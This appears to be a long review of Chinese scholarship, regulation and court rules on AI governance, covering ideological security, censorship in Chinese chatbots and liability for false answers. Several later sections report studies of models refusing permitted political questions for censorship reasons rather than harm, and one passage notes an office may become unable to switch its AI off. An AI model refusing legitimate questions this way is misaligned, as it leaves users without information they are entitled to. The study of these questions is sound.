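Yu and Huang (2025), in *The Shaping and Impact of Next Generation Artificial General Intelligence*, focus more on change over time. Yu Nanping teaches politics at East China Normal University and Huang Hao at the Chongqing Party school. They expect AI to reshape state governance in three stages, which they call externalisation, concomitance and symbiosis. In the labour office, an official might first paste a letter into a chatbot for a summary. Later the software would receive every request and the staff would organise their work around it. Eventually the office would write its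 rules and forms for the software and be unable to work without it.

They also name three practical risks. The first is conflict between AI advice and human decisions. An official who rejects the software's advice and turns out to be wrong will probably have to explain the mistake alone, while one who follows bad advice can point to the software. Careful officials may therefore follow its advice against their own judgement. A better accountability system could make this worse if it punished only the officials who disagree with the software.

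The second risk is that AI decisions will not fit actual conditions. A model might have been trained on the labour law but have no information that the worker's employer pays half of every wage in cash. The third risk is that AI will have effects nobody can foresee, which makes it the hardest to address with rules written in advance. Fu's regular reviews are the most relevant remedy, provided that the office can still turn the system off, which might not be possible by Yu and Huang's third stage.

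In *Paradoxes and Paradigm Shifts in the Logical Presuppositions of Algorithmic Governance*, Zhang Haizhu and Li Zhixin of Northeastern University in Shenyang trace such problems to the assumptions behind government by algorithm. They argue that it contains several paradoxes, including the self-fulfilling prophecy. If software predicts trouble at certain warehouses and an office sends more inspectors there, they will find more violations, and the prediction will look correct.

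Another paradox is that algorithms turn political choices into technical ones. Whether a labour office should favour quick settlements or full compensation is a political choice, but in software it can look like a technical setting. Zhang and Li want to "re-politicise" such decisions and put algorithms under political control. That would bring the choice into the open if workers and employers could argue about it, but it would change little if political control meant an instruction from a higher office. The regulators' guidelines already give higher levels of government much control, since county governments should in principle use the models of the level above them.

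AI in government is now an established subject in Chinese public administration. The Journal of Public Administration (2026), published at Sun Yat-sen University, opened its February issue with a special section on AI that includes an article on "street-level bureaucrats", the officials who deal directly with the public.

### When the state is the danger

In 1651 Thomas Hobbes compared the state, which people create for their protection and then have to live under, to the biblical sea monster Leviathan. Chinese writers on AI often use the image but disagree about what it represents. Zhou and Hu both warn of a "technological Leviathan", which Hu attributes to algorithmic power and data monopolies. Li Xiangjie (2024), of Tianjin Normal University, argues in *人工智能时代的国家权力困境* that technology giants are weakening the state. Governments want to control these companies but also have to resist colluding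 with them.

Luo Biliang (2025), an economist at South China Agricultural University, thinks any large system of control is dangerous, whoever runs it. His article *利维坦：从农业到人工智能* opens with a Chinese case, which is still uncommon in this literature. During the 2023 Asian Games in Hangzhou, Luo writes, the organisers combined three million spectators' health codes, purchases and movements into digital profiles. The system could warn of dangerous crowding and send people coupons to draw them elsewhere.

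Few spectators would object to profiling meant to avoid a crush, but the same profiles could also show who had met whom. Luo blames the choices people make in each era, above all their love of efficiency, and wants transparent algorithms in place of hidden data. With transparency, spectators would know what the organisers knew about them, but that would not by itself let anyone make the organisers delete it.

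The warehouse worker has a similar problem. The Shenzhen system helps her claim severance pay, but officials using its other half see a case that may need controlling. If ten of her colleagues asked the same question that week, the software might report a possible collective dispute. Officials could use the warning to inspect the warehouse or to press the workers to keep quiet. The editors who published CAICT's report in English suspected that many local governments would use large models to strengthen surveillance, because so many were interested in detecting and suppressing unrest early. Neither the regulators' guidelines nor the scholars' main remedies would separate the two uses. Secrecy rules keep her complaint from outsiders, but not from the officials who control "key cases".

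Wang Jinliang and Ye Wenjie, of East China University of Political Science and Law, go further than most scholars in treating state power as part of the danger. Their *Sciviathan of Space and Scitopia of Space* (2024) describes two possible futures. In one, ChatGPT and similar systems speed up the expansion of capital, strengthen domination under state ideology and help powerful countries extend their reach, producing a "Sciviathan", or scientific Leviathan. The Chinese abstract calls it totalitarian (极权式), while the English one uses the milder "authoritarian".

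In the second future, "Scitopia", people use the same technology to deliberate. Government becomes flatter and more adaptable, the state's autonomy spreads outwards, and countries negotiate as equals. The last sentence of the English abstract swaps the two names, so it appears to recommend the Sciviathan.

Wang and Ye don't say which states they have in mind, so a censor can read the article as a warning about the United States. Their remedy is also vague. They believe power tends to concentrate and people must actively work to spread it. But Scitopia requires many different groups to control the technology well, and they would already need some power to do so. In the labour office, the two futures might differ in whether workers and unions can see how the software sorts disputes and get it changed.

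In 2020, before generative AI became widely known, Ren Jiantao, a political scientist at Tsinghua University, made the fullest case for limiting the state. His translator, David Ownby, describes him in *An Ounce of Prevention* as a conservative liberal who supports constitutional rule. Ren begins with the difference between good government and good governance. Good government is about who holds power and how the people control it, which for Ren means democracy. Good governance is about results, which many countries measure by economic growth. A state can therefore appear to govern well without being accountable to anyone. Ren insists that good government and good governance cannot be separated.

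Ren thinks new technology makes the separation more dangerous. He expects states to adopt AI because it promises growth and order, and to avoid asking whether their use of it is legitimate. Ambitious officials, in his view, will use it to advance their careers. He notes that many states had already installed error-prone face recognition in public places and collected big data with almost no guarantee of privacy. He writes that technology can maintain order but can also lead to "over-control and bring society into a state of dead silence".

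The rest of his argument is much less reliable. Ren claims that modern government rests on the certainty of Newton's physics and that quantum mechanics will undermine it. But uncertainty about an electron's position doesn't make a government's decisions less predictable. He also takes seriously unconfirmed reports that nearly 60 species of aliens live on Earth. His political point doesn't depend on these claims, because officials with few limits on their power can misuse face recognition either way.

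Ren calls for three "expansions", the first of rights and the second of democracy. His examples of expanded rights are mostly for machines, human-machine hybrids and people who might one day live forever. The warehouse worker needs more ordinary rights, such as knowing which officials have read her complaint and having a person reconsider her case. Under expanded democracy, citizens would help set the agenda, gather resources and judge results, so workers would have a say in whether a service that advises them should also monitor them. Ownby calls Ren's hopes for this kind of participation "radically optimistic if not utopian".

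The third expansion, of limits on power, addresses the danger from the state more directly than anything Zhou, Liu and Wu, or Yu and Huang propose. A small example would be a rule barring the labour bureau from using workers' requests for advice to monitor disputes. But an outside body would need the power to inspect the bureau's records and punish it, and Ren does not explain how such a body could gain that power in a system where the Party leads the courts, the legislature and the official unions.

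## The security view: ideology, foreign models and dependence

While Ren wants to limit the state's use of AI, many other Chinese scholars worry that AI could threaten the state, and above all ideological security (意识形态安全), the protection of the Party's official values and narratives from rival ones. They argue that a model trained mostly on foreign text conveys foreign values to its users. Scholars of international relations add that a foreign government could deliberately exploit such a model, and that China still needs foreign technology to build its own models.

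### From data to answer

Wang Qianyi (2024), of the School of Marxism at Shaanxi University of Technology, writes in *ChatGPT等生成式人工智能诱发意识形态风险的机制、逻辑与治理* that ideological risk comes from the data, gets worse in the algorithm and spreads outward from the model.

Suppose a Chinese student asks a chatbot why the Soviet Union collapsed. Much English-language writing blames the planned economy and people's wish for freedom, while Party writing blames the Soviet leadership for giving up its beliefs. If the training text contained 80 passages with the Western explanation for every 20 with the Party's, a model that copied these proportions would give the Western one 80% of the time. But developers usually set their systems to favour likely answers, and they train them further on ratings from people who may prefer the explanation they already know. If these steps raised the share to 98%, only 2 students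 in 100 would get the Party's account. The others would get the Western one as plain fact, with no author named, whereas in a library they might have seen two books that disagreed.

In *生成式人工智能应用引发的意识形态安全风险及其应对* (2024), Sun Chengyu and Wang Yonggui of Nanjing Normal University name three causes of ideological risk: the values already present in a system before anyone uses it, changes in how information spreads, and people who use the system as a tool. Only the third requires intent, so they allow that the risk can also arise by accident.

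One of the risks they list is 管理失控, "loss of control over management". Elsewhere 失控 usually refers to losing control of AI systems, but here it means that the authorities can no longer manage ideology by their traditional methods, so a keyword search for "loss of control" in Chinese journals would mix two different fears. Their other two risks are infiltration through technology and a weaker public attachment to official values. They recommend ideological guidance, better technology, stronger laws and more rational users. The last of these would be the least restrictive, since people who can judge an answer for themselves need less protection from it.

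Zhao Xiqun and Chen Xinming (2025) extend the argument to text-to-video models in *文生视频模型的意识形态风险及其防范化解之策*. They see risks to political direction, values and the guidance of public opinion, and trace them to the models' technical origins, narrative methods and place in society. Video makes the data problem harder to avoid. A chatbot can decline to discuss family life, but any video of "a happy family at dinner" has to show what the house looks like, who cooks and how many children there are, and the model takes those details from its training material.

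Wang Qianyi also argues that the "logic of capital" weakens official ideology by producing endless entertainment, a worship of digital things and "digital colonisation". By that reasoning, a Chinese video app run for profit is also a danger. But Wang proposes closing the technological gap, breaking out of an encirclement by "digital imperialism" and defending sovereignty over new online spaces, which would do little about such an app.

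### Models as instruments of power

Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong (2023), of Huaqiao University, made the international-relations version of this argument in *A Reshaped World?*, soon after ChatGPT appeared. They divide power into technical, institutional and discursive power, which is influence over what people say and believe. They argue that whoever sets a model's algorithms and content preferences holds discursive power, and that this influence is harder to notice than earlier kinds. Readers usually know which country a newspaper comes from, but a chatbot answers each person separately and in private.

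Huang and Yao then explain how a state could use this power. People's conversations with a chatbot reveal their interests, habits and state of mind. An adversary could use these conversations to profile whole groups and write propaganda for each in a style it already likes, replacing "indiscriminate delivery" with delivery that is "precise and differentiated". It could also profile political leaders from their speeches, and detect preparations for war by combining scattered data on port traffic and shipments of key resources. Technologically weak countries would become transparent to technologically strong ones, and the gap would keep growing. They call this a "Matthew effect", in which those who have much receive more.

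These arguments are about what is possible. Huang and Yao criticise Western media coverage of China at length, but they give no example of a government changing a chatbot's answers. They also warn that social groups with the technology will compete with the state for the "right to interpret the truth" (真相阐释权). These groups could include Chinese citizens with a video generator.

In *论通用人工智能的新突破对世界政治经济的多重影响*, Gao Qiqi (2024), then at East China University of Political Science and Law, expects the United States to keep its most advanced AI at home through a "small yard, high fence" strategy, meaning strict controls on a few key technologies, and to strengthen its lead through alliances based on shared values. Gao also expects it to use that lead for political ends, possibly by manipulating public opinion to bring down other governments. In Gao's view, large models would upset the "asymmetric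 balance" that China and the United States had reached in AI.

Li Zihao, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Wang Yingchun, of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, worry more about supplies than opinions. In *Identification and Response to the Security Risks of Generative AI in China*, Li and Wang (2026) used experts' judgements to assess how technological decoupling from the United States could hurt Chinese developers. They sorted the risks into three layers:

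| Layer | What China could lose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Computing power, data, development tools | The US government blocks sales of advanced chips |
| Technology | Algorithms, computing architectures, open-source platforms | A foreign site for sharing code closes Chinese accounts |
| Application | Foreign markets, through lost sales or security requirements | A government bans a Chinese chatbot from its offices |

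The examples are illustrations. Li and Wang recommend a national coordinating body and a foundation layer that China controls itself.

The argument about supplies conflicts with the argument about ideology. Li and Wang count losing the supply of data as a danger, and much of the world's useful training text is foreign. Wang Qianyi, however, thinks the ideological danger begins with the data. A developer can satisfy both arguments only by training on the foreign text and correcting the model afterwards, which is roughly what Chinese companies do.

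### The minister's essay

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay in *China Cyberspace*, the internet regulator's magazine, that lists six risks from AI. Chen runs China's main civilian intelligence agency, so the essay is much better evidence of official thinking than any journal article.

| Risk | What Chen Yixin points to |
|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes, generated posts and automated accounts that spread political rumours cheaply and in bulk |
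| Cyberattacks | Models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which make it easier to find and exploit software flaws |
| Spying and leaks | Foreign agencies' data mining, Chinese users who put sensitive information into foreign products, and flaws in open-source agents such as one nicknamed "lobster" |
| Monopoly | Trade blacklists, control of industry standards and closed-source products |
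| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear responsibility and laws that lag behind |
| War | AI that helped to identify targets and make decisions in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran |

All six risks appear in some form in Huang and Yao's article from three years earlier. The ministry need not have read it, since these fears were common by then. Huang and Yao also discussed unemployment, which is missing from the minister's list, probably because it falls outside an intelligence agency's work.

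The minister's account of political security concerns "hostile forces" who use generative AI to fabricate rumours and stir up conflict. Unlike the journals, it does not claim that a model absorbs foreign values from its training text, and its warning about foreign products is about leaks. The essay's warning about cyberattacks is more concrete than the one about public opinion because it names actual systems.

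In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke pointed out that the essay never mentions human extinction. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg story, noted that it ignored Anthropic's and OpenAI's calls to slow down, which were then in the news. Le Grand Continent's *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (2026) concluded that the Party worries mainly about its hold on politics.

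But the minister did not propose slowing AI down. In David Cowhig's translation, innovation is the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement". According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), the minister's proposals include stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks, research on chips and basic software, and faster legislation.

The essay is in some tension with Xi's speech in Shanghai two months earlier, in which he called on countries to oppose stretching the concept of national security in AI and putting their own security above that of others (Xinhua, 2026). An intelligence chief who finds security risks in everything from biased algorithms to industry standards is stretching that concept considerably. A Chinese official could answer that Xi was objecting to measures that harm other countries, such as export controls,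 rather than to broad precautions at home, but American officials also defend export controls as precautions.

Jinghan Zeng of City University of Hong Kong, in *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), explains this exchange as a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. Zeng traces the current round to ChatGPT, which made Chinese observers fear both falling behind and losing control of ideology. China responded by regulating generative AI and advancing its own models. One of them, DeepSeek, then alarmed the United States, and the race intensified.

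States can sometimes ease a security dilemma by showing that they mean no harm. The United States could, for example, let outsiders check that no agency had tampered with a model. That would address Gao's fear of deliberate manipulation but not Wang Qianyi's, since Wang argues that even an honest company's model carries foreign values.

### How Chinese developers correct their models

Since 2023 the regulator has required generative AI services to uphold the twelve core socialist values: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. Few people anywhere would object to these words, so what the rule requires depends on how officials interpret them.

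Nancy Yu, in an early 2024 article for ChinaTalk, described two methods that developers probably use. One is value training, which adjusts the model itself until its answers fit the official interpretation. Western companies use the same technique for alignment. The other is a keyword filter, a separate program that checks the user's question and the model's answer for sensitive terms, such as leaders' names or Tiananmen Square. If it finds one, the user has to start a new conversation.

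A downloaded open model retains the effects of its value training but lacks the filter on the company's website. Yu therefore compared the website and downloadable versions of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qianwen (Qwen) and Baichuan, and tested Yi only in its downloadable form. Yu asked the models whether they agreed with seven political statements and gave them several open questions in Chinese and English.

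DeepSeek's answers favored the Party in both the downloadable and website versions, so its slant was in the model and not just in a filter. Yi gave mostly liberal answers. Qianwen's and Baichuan's answers varied with the version and the language, and sometimes changed when Yu repeated a question. When Yu asked in Chinese whether China had the rule of law, the downloadable Baichuan answered that those in power could interfere with the courts. The website version answered that China was a socialist country under the rule of law, with independent courts. In English, the website version answered that China had rule *by* law, meaning that the government uses the law but does not have to obey it.

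Yu also found that control made some answers worse. DeepSeek's website gave short replies that repeated official positions, and one version of Qianwen produced nonsense about "tomato trade" when it discussed the rule of law. On questions that triggered no censorship, the best Chinese models came close to ChatGPT. The test covered only four models, all long out of date. It also could not isolate the filter's effect on the difference between versions, because a company may run a different model on its website from the one it releases.

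Huang and Yao also want companies to report their training data to the government, and a government team to inspect each system regularly and give it a score that affects the company's credit rating and taxes. This would give companies a strong reason to block anything doubtful, because they would lose money for an offending answer but probably not for an unnecessary refusal.

### Testing the claim

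The best evidence for the scholars' claim comes from *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025). Researchers from three Hong Kong universities and Sharif University of Technology in Iran gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires on morals and values, then compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model to answer as a Chinese person, made only a small difference.

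This supports Wang Qianyi's view that values enter a model with its data. It also casts doubt on the remedy, because the Chinese models still leaned American after whatever value training their developers had given them. That training may mostly change answers on sensitive political subjects rather than everyday moral attitudes. A questionnaire also records only a model's answers to direct questions, which may express different values from the stories or essays it writes.

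On political subjects, a model's origin seems to matter more. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) compared the moral judgements in popular models' descriptions of prominent political figures, written in the six official languages of the United Nations. The judgements varied with the model's region of origin and, within the same model, with the language used. Chinese models made for foreign users differed from those made for the domestic market. American models differed from one another on progressive values, which suggests that companies, not the US government, determined their slant. This fits Huang and Yao's point about whoever sets the algorithm better than it fits Gao's fear of a coordinated American campaign.

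Refusals are easier to count than values but harder to interpret. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about those from other regions. The models may have refused some of these questions because they did not know the person. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), DeepSeek refused 2.5% of requests in English and 2.7% in Chinese, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.4%. Both caught sensitive Chinese topics most often, but the concerns behind these similar rates were very different. DeepSeek refused requests on topics including freedom of speech, liberalism and the persecution of intellectuals, while OpenAI's tool flagged subjects such as the one-child policy, usually for violence.

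*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tries to separate politics from general caution by comparing how four Chinese and four American models respond to 58 political and 58 non-political harmful requests of similar severity. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Chinese models refuse 70% of the political requests and 50% of the others, while the American models refuse 45% and 40%. The Chinese models would refuse more of both kinds, but their refusal rate would be 20 points higher for political requests, compared with 5 points higher for the American models. General caution alone would not explain that 15-point difference. With only eight models, however, there are 70 ways to choose which four are labeled Chinese, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in 70.

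*InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models will help with influence campaigns, makes a similar comparison across 19 models. It measures how often each model complies with requests about harmless political claims and about claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting and human rights documents. For ten of the models, compliance was less than 10 points lower on the claims about China. The paper concludes that censorship accounts for part of the low compliance of models from two Chinese laboratories, which might otherwise have been mistaken for the result of good safety training. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied with 70% of the harmless requests and 83% of those critical of China. The paper takes this as a sign that the model has no filter for China, but a Chinese security scholar could take it as a sign of bias.

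These studies tested models, not the people who use them, but the security view also needs evidence that models change users' opinions. Researchers could randomly assign Chinese-speaking volunteers to use models with different slants for several months and survey their views before and after. If the groups' views did not diverge, the slant would be a much weaker reason for controlling what models generate.

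### The censorship objection

The same argument could justify almost any censorship. It holds that text carries values, that values competing with the Party's endanger security, and that the state should therefore correct the text or keep it out. No step depends on AI or on anything foreign, so the argument applies equally to a novel, a newspaper or a Chinese professor's lecture. DeepSeek's refusals to discuss liberalism in China and the persecution of Chinese intellectuals show where it can lead, since both are part of the country's own history. Yu called value training "a powerful tool for the Chinese government to restrict the chatbots".

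People who hold the security view have three replies. First, they say no model is neutral. Every developer decides which answers to reward, and Western companies train their systems to refuse some requests, so China is only doing openly what others do without admitting it. Second, they can appeal to sovereignty. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) asks companies that supply AI abroad to obey local laws, and opposes using a lead in AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in another country's social system. Third, Huang and Yao argue that easily made fakes hurt everyone, because people who can no longer recognise a fake start to doubt true reports.

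The measurements support the reply about neutrality, but that reply is a better argument for letting people choose among models than for control. If every model has a slant, people can notice it by comparing several models. The student who asked about the Soviet Union would learn more from one model that gives the Western explanation and another that gives the Party's than from either alone.

Sovereignty is a reasonable argument against a foreign company that breaks Chinese law or a foreign agency that runs fake accounts, but it does not apply when a Chinese citizen asks a Chinese model about Chinese history. The reply about fakes justifies action against forged videos, but the claims in *InfoOps Bench* that some Chinese models avoided were well documented.

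Huang and Yao also give a reason to be cautious about the whole approach. They predict that governments on guard against disinformation will tend to blame other countries, especially hostile ones, for trouble in domestic public opinion. They mean this as a warning about distrust between states, but a government that made this mistake would also treat its citizens' complaints as foreign attacks.

A narrower policy could avoid much of the objection. The state could require companies to disclose where a model comes from and what its value training covers, act against fake accounts and forged videos, and otherwise leave models' answers alone. This would deal with most of the minister's first risk, but it would not satisfy Sun and Wang Yonggui, because people could still read rival accounts and find them more convincing than the Party's.

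## The legal view: which risks to regulate, and how

Chinese legal scholars have to turn fears about ideology, data and false information into duties that a company can follow and a court can enforce. They start from rules the government wrote within months of ChatGPT's release. They disagree mainly about how early the state should step in, who should pay when a model causes harm, and whether China needs a single AI law.

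### The 2023 Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, and the rules took effect on 15 August. They cover services open to the public in China, so they do not apply to a chatbot that a hospital builds only for its own staff. Providers must train their models on lawful data and respect intellectual property. Article 4 adds duties to uphold the core socialist values, avoid discrimination, deal fairly in business, respect individuals' rights and be reasonably transparent and reliable. Under Article 9, a provider has the responsibilities of an online content producer for what its model generates.

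Article 17 requires providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people (具有舆论属性或者社会动员能力) to register with the regulator and pass a security assessment before release (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The rule depends on a service's possible influence on the public, which is a poor guide to other dangers. It would probably cover a popular chatbot for writing essays, but might not cover a program that gave bad medical advice to a few hundred patients.

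Zhang Linghan (2026), in *Progressive AI regulation*, says that the Measures deal mainly with services and the security of their content, and leave developers room to improve the underlying models. Regulators had already focused their 2022 deepfake rules on providers, which must label generated content, correct false information and oversee both their technology suppliers and their users. Focusing on providers makes supervision easier, because officials can monitor a few hundred companies more easily than hundreds of millions of users. It also means that companies make most of the decisions about which answers are too risky.

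The Measures are ministerial rules, so they rank below laws passed by the national legislature. Zeng Lin, a lawyer in Hangzhou, explains in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (*Procuratorial Daily*, 2026) that a court can use them to judge how careful a company should have been, but not as the direct basis for deciding a copyright claim. A company that complies with the Measures can therefore still lose in court.

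### Sorting the risks

Chen Rui and Jiang Yihui (2024), in *生成式AI的治理研究*, divide ChatGPT's risks into those of training, output and use. A single false answer could belong to any of these. If a chatbot falsely says that a restaurant owner named Lin went to prison for selling spoiled meat, the model might have learned an old rumour from its training data or confused her with someone of the same name, or a user might have tricked it into making the claim and then posted the answer.

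Chen and Jiang, of Chongqing University's law school, propose standard training datasets that government and industry bodies would build together and update on a schedule. They would also require the people who train models to hold a licence. China already certifies these workers' skills, but the licence would be mandatory, and some tasks would require a higher grade. Companies, outside auditors and users would check the algorithms, and companies would use the resulting corrections in later training.

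A cleaner dataset might remove the rumour about Lin, but it would not stop a model from confusing two people. Licences would control who rates a model's answers but would not change the instructions companies give the raters. User corrections would deal with Lin's problem more directly. A rival restaurant could use them to spread the rumour, however, so Chen and Jiang want companies to screen corrections.

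In *论类ChatGPT通用人工智能治理* (2023), Zou Kailiang and Liu Zubing of East China Jiaotong University sort risks by what they threaten, including ideology, intelligence, public safety, data and economic development. They treat all of these risks as matters of national security. They also worry that AI could leave industries with little reason to move to poorer countries, which would then lose a common route to growth.

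They propose a security review of algorithms. Reviewers could catch a model that leaked data or gave forbidden political answers to common questions. But they can try only a sample of possible questions, so they would almost certainly miss one false sentence about a restaurant owner. A review also would not compensate Lin.

### Agile governance

Other scholars doubt that regulators can identify the important risks in advance. They favour "agile governance" (敏捷治理), in which regulators start with light rules and revise them as harms appear. Hua's *Agile Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China* traces the term to a 2018 World Economic Forum white paper. Xue Lan did much to develop the idea in China. In Sinica Podcast's *Agile Governance*, he describes it as a change of mindset, a partnership between regulators and companies, and a preference for light-touch tools.

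Xue Lan, Jia Kai and Zhao Jing (2024), in *人工智能敏捷治理实践*, try to make the idea of agile governance more precise. They observe that almost everyone supports agility but few have explained how a regulator could achieve it. Government departments work through fixed hierarchies and have trouble responding to uncertainty. The three therefore compared how different parts of the AI industry develop and how other countries govern them. Under their scheme, a regulator classifies an industry's risks by the industry's features, then chooses a combination of tools from a matching toolbox.

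For example, suppose five large companies run most general chatbots and thousands of small firms sell face-swapping tools. A regulator could meet the five companies regularly and revise its demands every few months. It could not do that with thousands of firms, so a simple rule for them, such as a compulsory label on every altered video, would probably work better. An outsider could also check whether the regulator had followed its own classification in choosing its methods, which would be harder with a general promise to be agile. But the scheme is for regulators and does not settle who should compensate Lin.

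Partnership also has limits. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) recounts how, between 2020 and 2022, the state that now offers companies partnership fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and halted the share listing of its affiliate Ant Group. Companies know they can lose officials' goodwill, so they have reason to agree with them. People like Lin take no part in these discussions.

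Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision with some rules relaxed, are one of the main agile tools. In *静态到敏捷*, Lü Yue and colleagues (2026) compared AI sandboxes in nine countries and found that they differed on basics such as legal authority and the limits of what regulators could allow. In *实验主义治理*, Xu Lei (2026) of Nanjing Agricultural University goes further and wants exemptions from liability as part of a system in which the government learns by experiment. If a sandbox suspended only fines, Lin could still sue the company, but if it also suspended lawsuits, she would have to bear her losses herself.

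### A thin layer of hard rules

Jiang Xiaojuan, an economist and former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, would leave more of the work to companies and users. In a July 2025 talk at Tsinghua, which the blogger aritang summarised in *On Gov-Market Boundary in the Digital Era*, she argued that AI gives the government better information but also helps markets and civil society to work better, so the technology alone does not justify a larger state. In one of her examples, governments built unstaffed street libraries that had few books and rarely received new ones, and eventually dismantled them. By contrast, WeChat Read, a commercial app, serves hundreds of millions of readers.

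She proposed a small set of binding rules, on matters such as transparency, together with many "soft" rules that companies and communities make themselves, such as terms of service, industry codes and the norms of open-source developers. Her evidence came from Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao, whose terms allowed Tencent to train its AI on novels that people uploaded. Users of the social media app Xiaohongshu (RedNote) noticed this, and after a public outcry Tencent revised the terms three times in five days, before regulators had reacted.

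The case shows that public pressure can work faster than the law. But anyone could read the clause, and the many people it affected could complain together. Lin is complaining alone about an answer that few others have seen.

Liu Xiaoxiao and Yang Guoliang (2025), in *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径*, seem to support Jiang's view that China needs more soft rules. They found that binding rules dominated the policy texts they studied from 2017 to 2024 and that soft constraints were weak. But they studied only documents from government departments, so they would have missed most of the company terms and community norms that Jiang has in mind.

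### Who pays for a false answer

Suppose company A developed the model and company B runs the chatbot. The false story costs Lin 2,000 yuan a day in lost bookings. She finds out after 10 days and complains to B, which takes another 20 days to fix the problem. By then she has lost 60,000 yuan, 20,000 before her complaint and 40,000 after it.

Chen and Jiang would make the developer and the provider jointly and severally liable, so Lin could claim the full 60,000 yuan from either company. A and B would then divide the bill between themselves. If B had gone bankrupt, A would still have to pay her. If a user had broken the law by using the chatbot to make up the story and spread it, the user would be liable, and B would have a "safe harbour", which protects companies from liability if they act promptly once notified.

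Jiang Xiaojuan's scheme might help Lin sooner. A binding rule could require B to publish its complaints procedure, and B could promise under an industry code to make a correction within two days. A correction that quick would reduce her loss to 24,000 yuan. But she has no contract with B and may never have used its chatbot, so she probably couldn't enforce the promise. She would have to rely on ordinary civil law for compensation.

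On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles on how judges should apply that law in AI disputes. The Beijing News's *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026) reports that the judges who presented them reasoned that a provider cannot predict every prompt or check every answer, so it has no duty to screen them all in advance. It must act after a victim notifies it, whether the model invented the claim or a malicious user induced it. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua, adds in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that liability depends on fault. B would therefore probably owe Lin nothing for the first 10 days, but could owe her up to 40,000 yuan for its slow response.

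| Scheme | The model invents the story | A user induces and spreads it |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Jiang | A and B owe 60,000 yuan together | The user pays, and B has protection if it acts on notice |
| Jiang Xiaojuan | Community rules may bring a faster correction, and civil law decides who pays | The same |
| Supreme People's Court | B may owe up to 40,000 yuan for its delay | The user is liable, and B may be too if it fails to act on notice |

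The disagreement is mostly about what a company should have foreseen. Pan Jingui, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told *Procuratorial Daily* that developers shape a model's output by choosing the data, designing the model and filtering what it produces. In his view they play a substantial part in making the content, so the safe harbour that protected older internet platforms does not automatically apply to them. Neither A nor B could have foreseen the specific sentence about Lin, but both knew that language models invent facts about people.

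Yao Xu, a researcher at Fudan University, says in the university's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) that no country makes the developers of underlying models bear unlimited joint and several liability. Anyone can download an open model and change it, so its developer may have no connection to the eventual harm. The Supreme People's Court accepts part of this argument and lets judges excuse developers who supply some code modules free as open source and disclose their functions and risks. It is less clear whether this would protect a company that released a complete model.

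The court's rule gives B little financial reason to prevent false stories before anyone complains. Many people in Lin's position would never find out about the stories, because a chatbot answers each user privately. Chen and Jiang's rule would give both companies a reason to prevent false stories, but the cheapest way might be to refuse all questions about private individuals.

Correcting a model is also harder than deleting a post, since the model can repeat the claim the next day in different words. B could block Lin's name, but customers could then no longer ask the chatbot when her restaurant opens. The Beijing News noted that the meaning of "necessary measures" would depend on later cases. The court did help victims in two other ways. If a company refuses without good reason to produce records it holds, a judge may accept the victim's account of what the records would prove. A person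 facing damage that would be hard to repair can also ask for an order to stop it before the case ends.

### Whether China needs a single AI law

The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards an AI law, and repeated this in its 2024 plan. Expert drafts appeared soon after the first announcement, and DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) discussed one of them that August. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares such proposals with the existing mixture of laws, technical standards and rules for particular industries. Its case studies of self-driving cars and financial AI show how local experiments can become national standards without a general law.

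By 2025 the State Council's plan no longer listed the AI law by name. Singer and Sheehan attribute the delay to the government's wish to help Chinese companies catch up after ChatGPT. Zhang Linghan titled an analysis from that period after a Party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Shen used almost the same argument in 2026 to defend the court's moderate rules. Appeals to *anquan* (security) can therefore be used to justify fewer rules as well as more.

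Yao is one of the clearest opponents of a comprehensive law. He prefers to move "fast in small steps" by adjusting existing rules. He notes that nearly 800 models have already completed the government's filing process, which may itself need reform. He sees the European Union's AI Act as a warning, because the EU legislated early, still has many problems applying the rules to high-risk uses, and will find them extremely hard to change.

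An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the EU's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's July 2026 article "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The change supports Yao's claim that Europe legislated too early, but weakens his claim that such a law is very hard to adjust.

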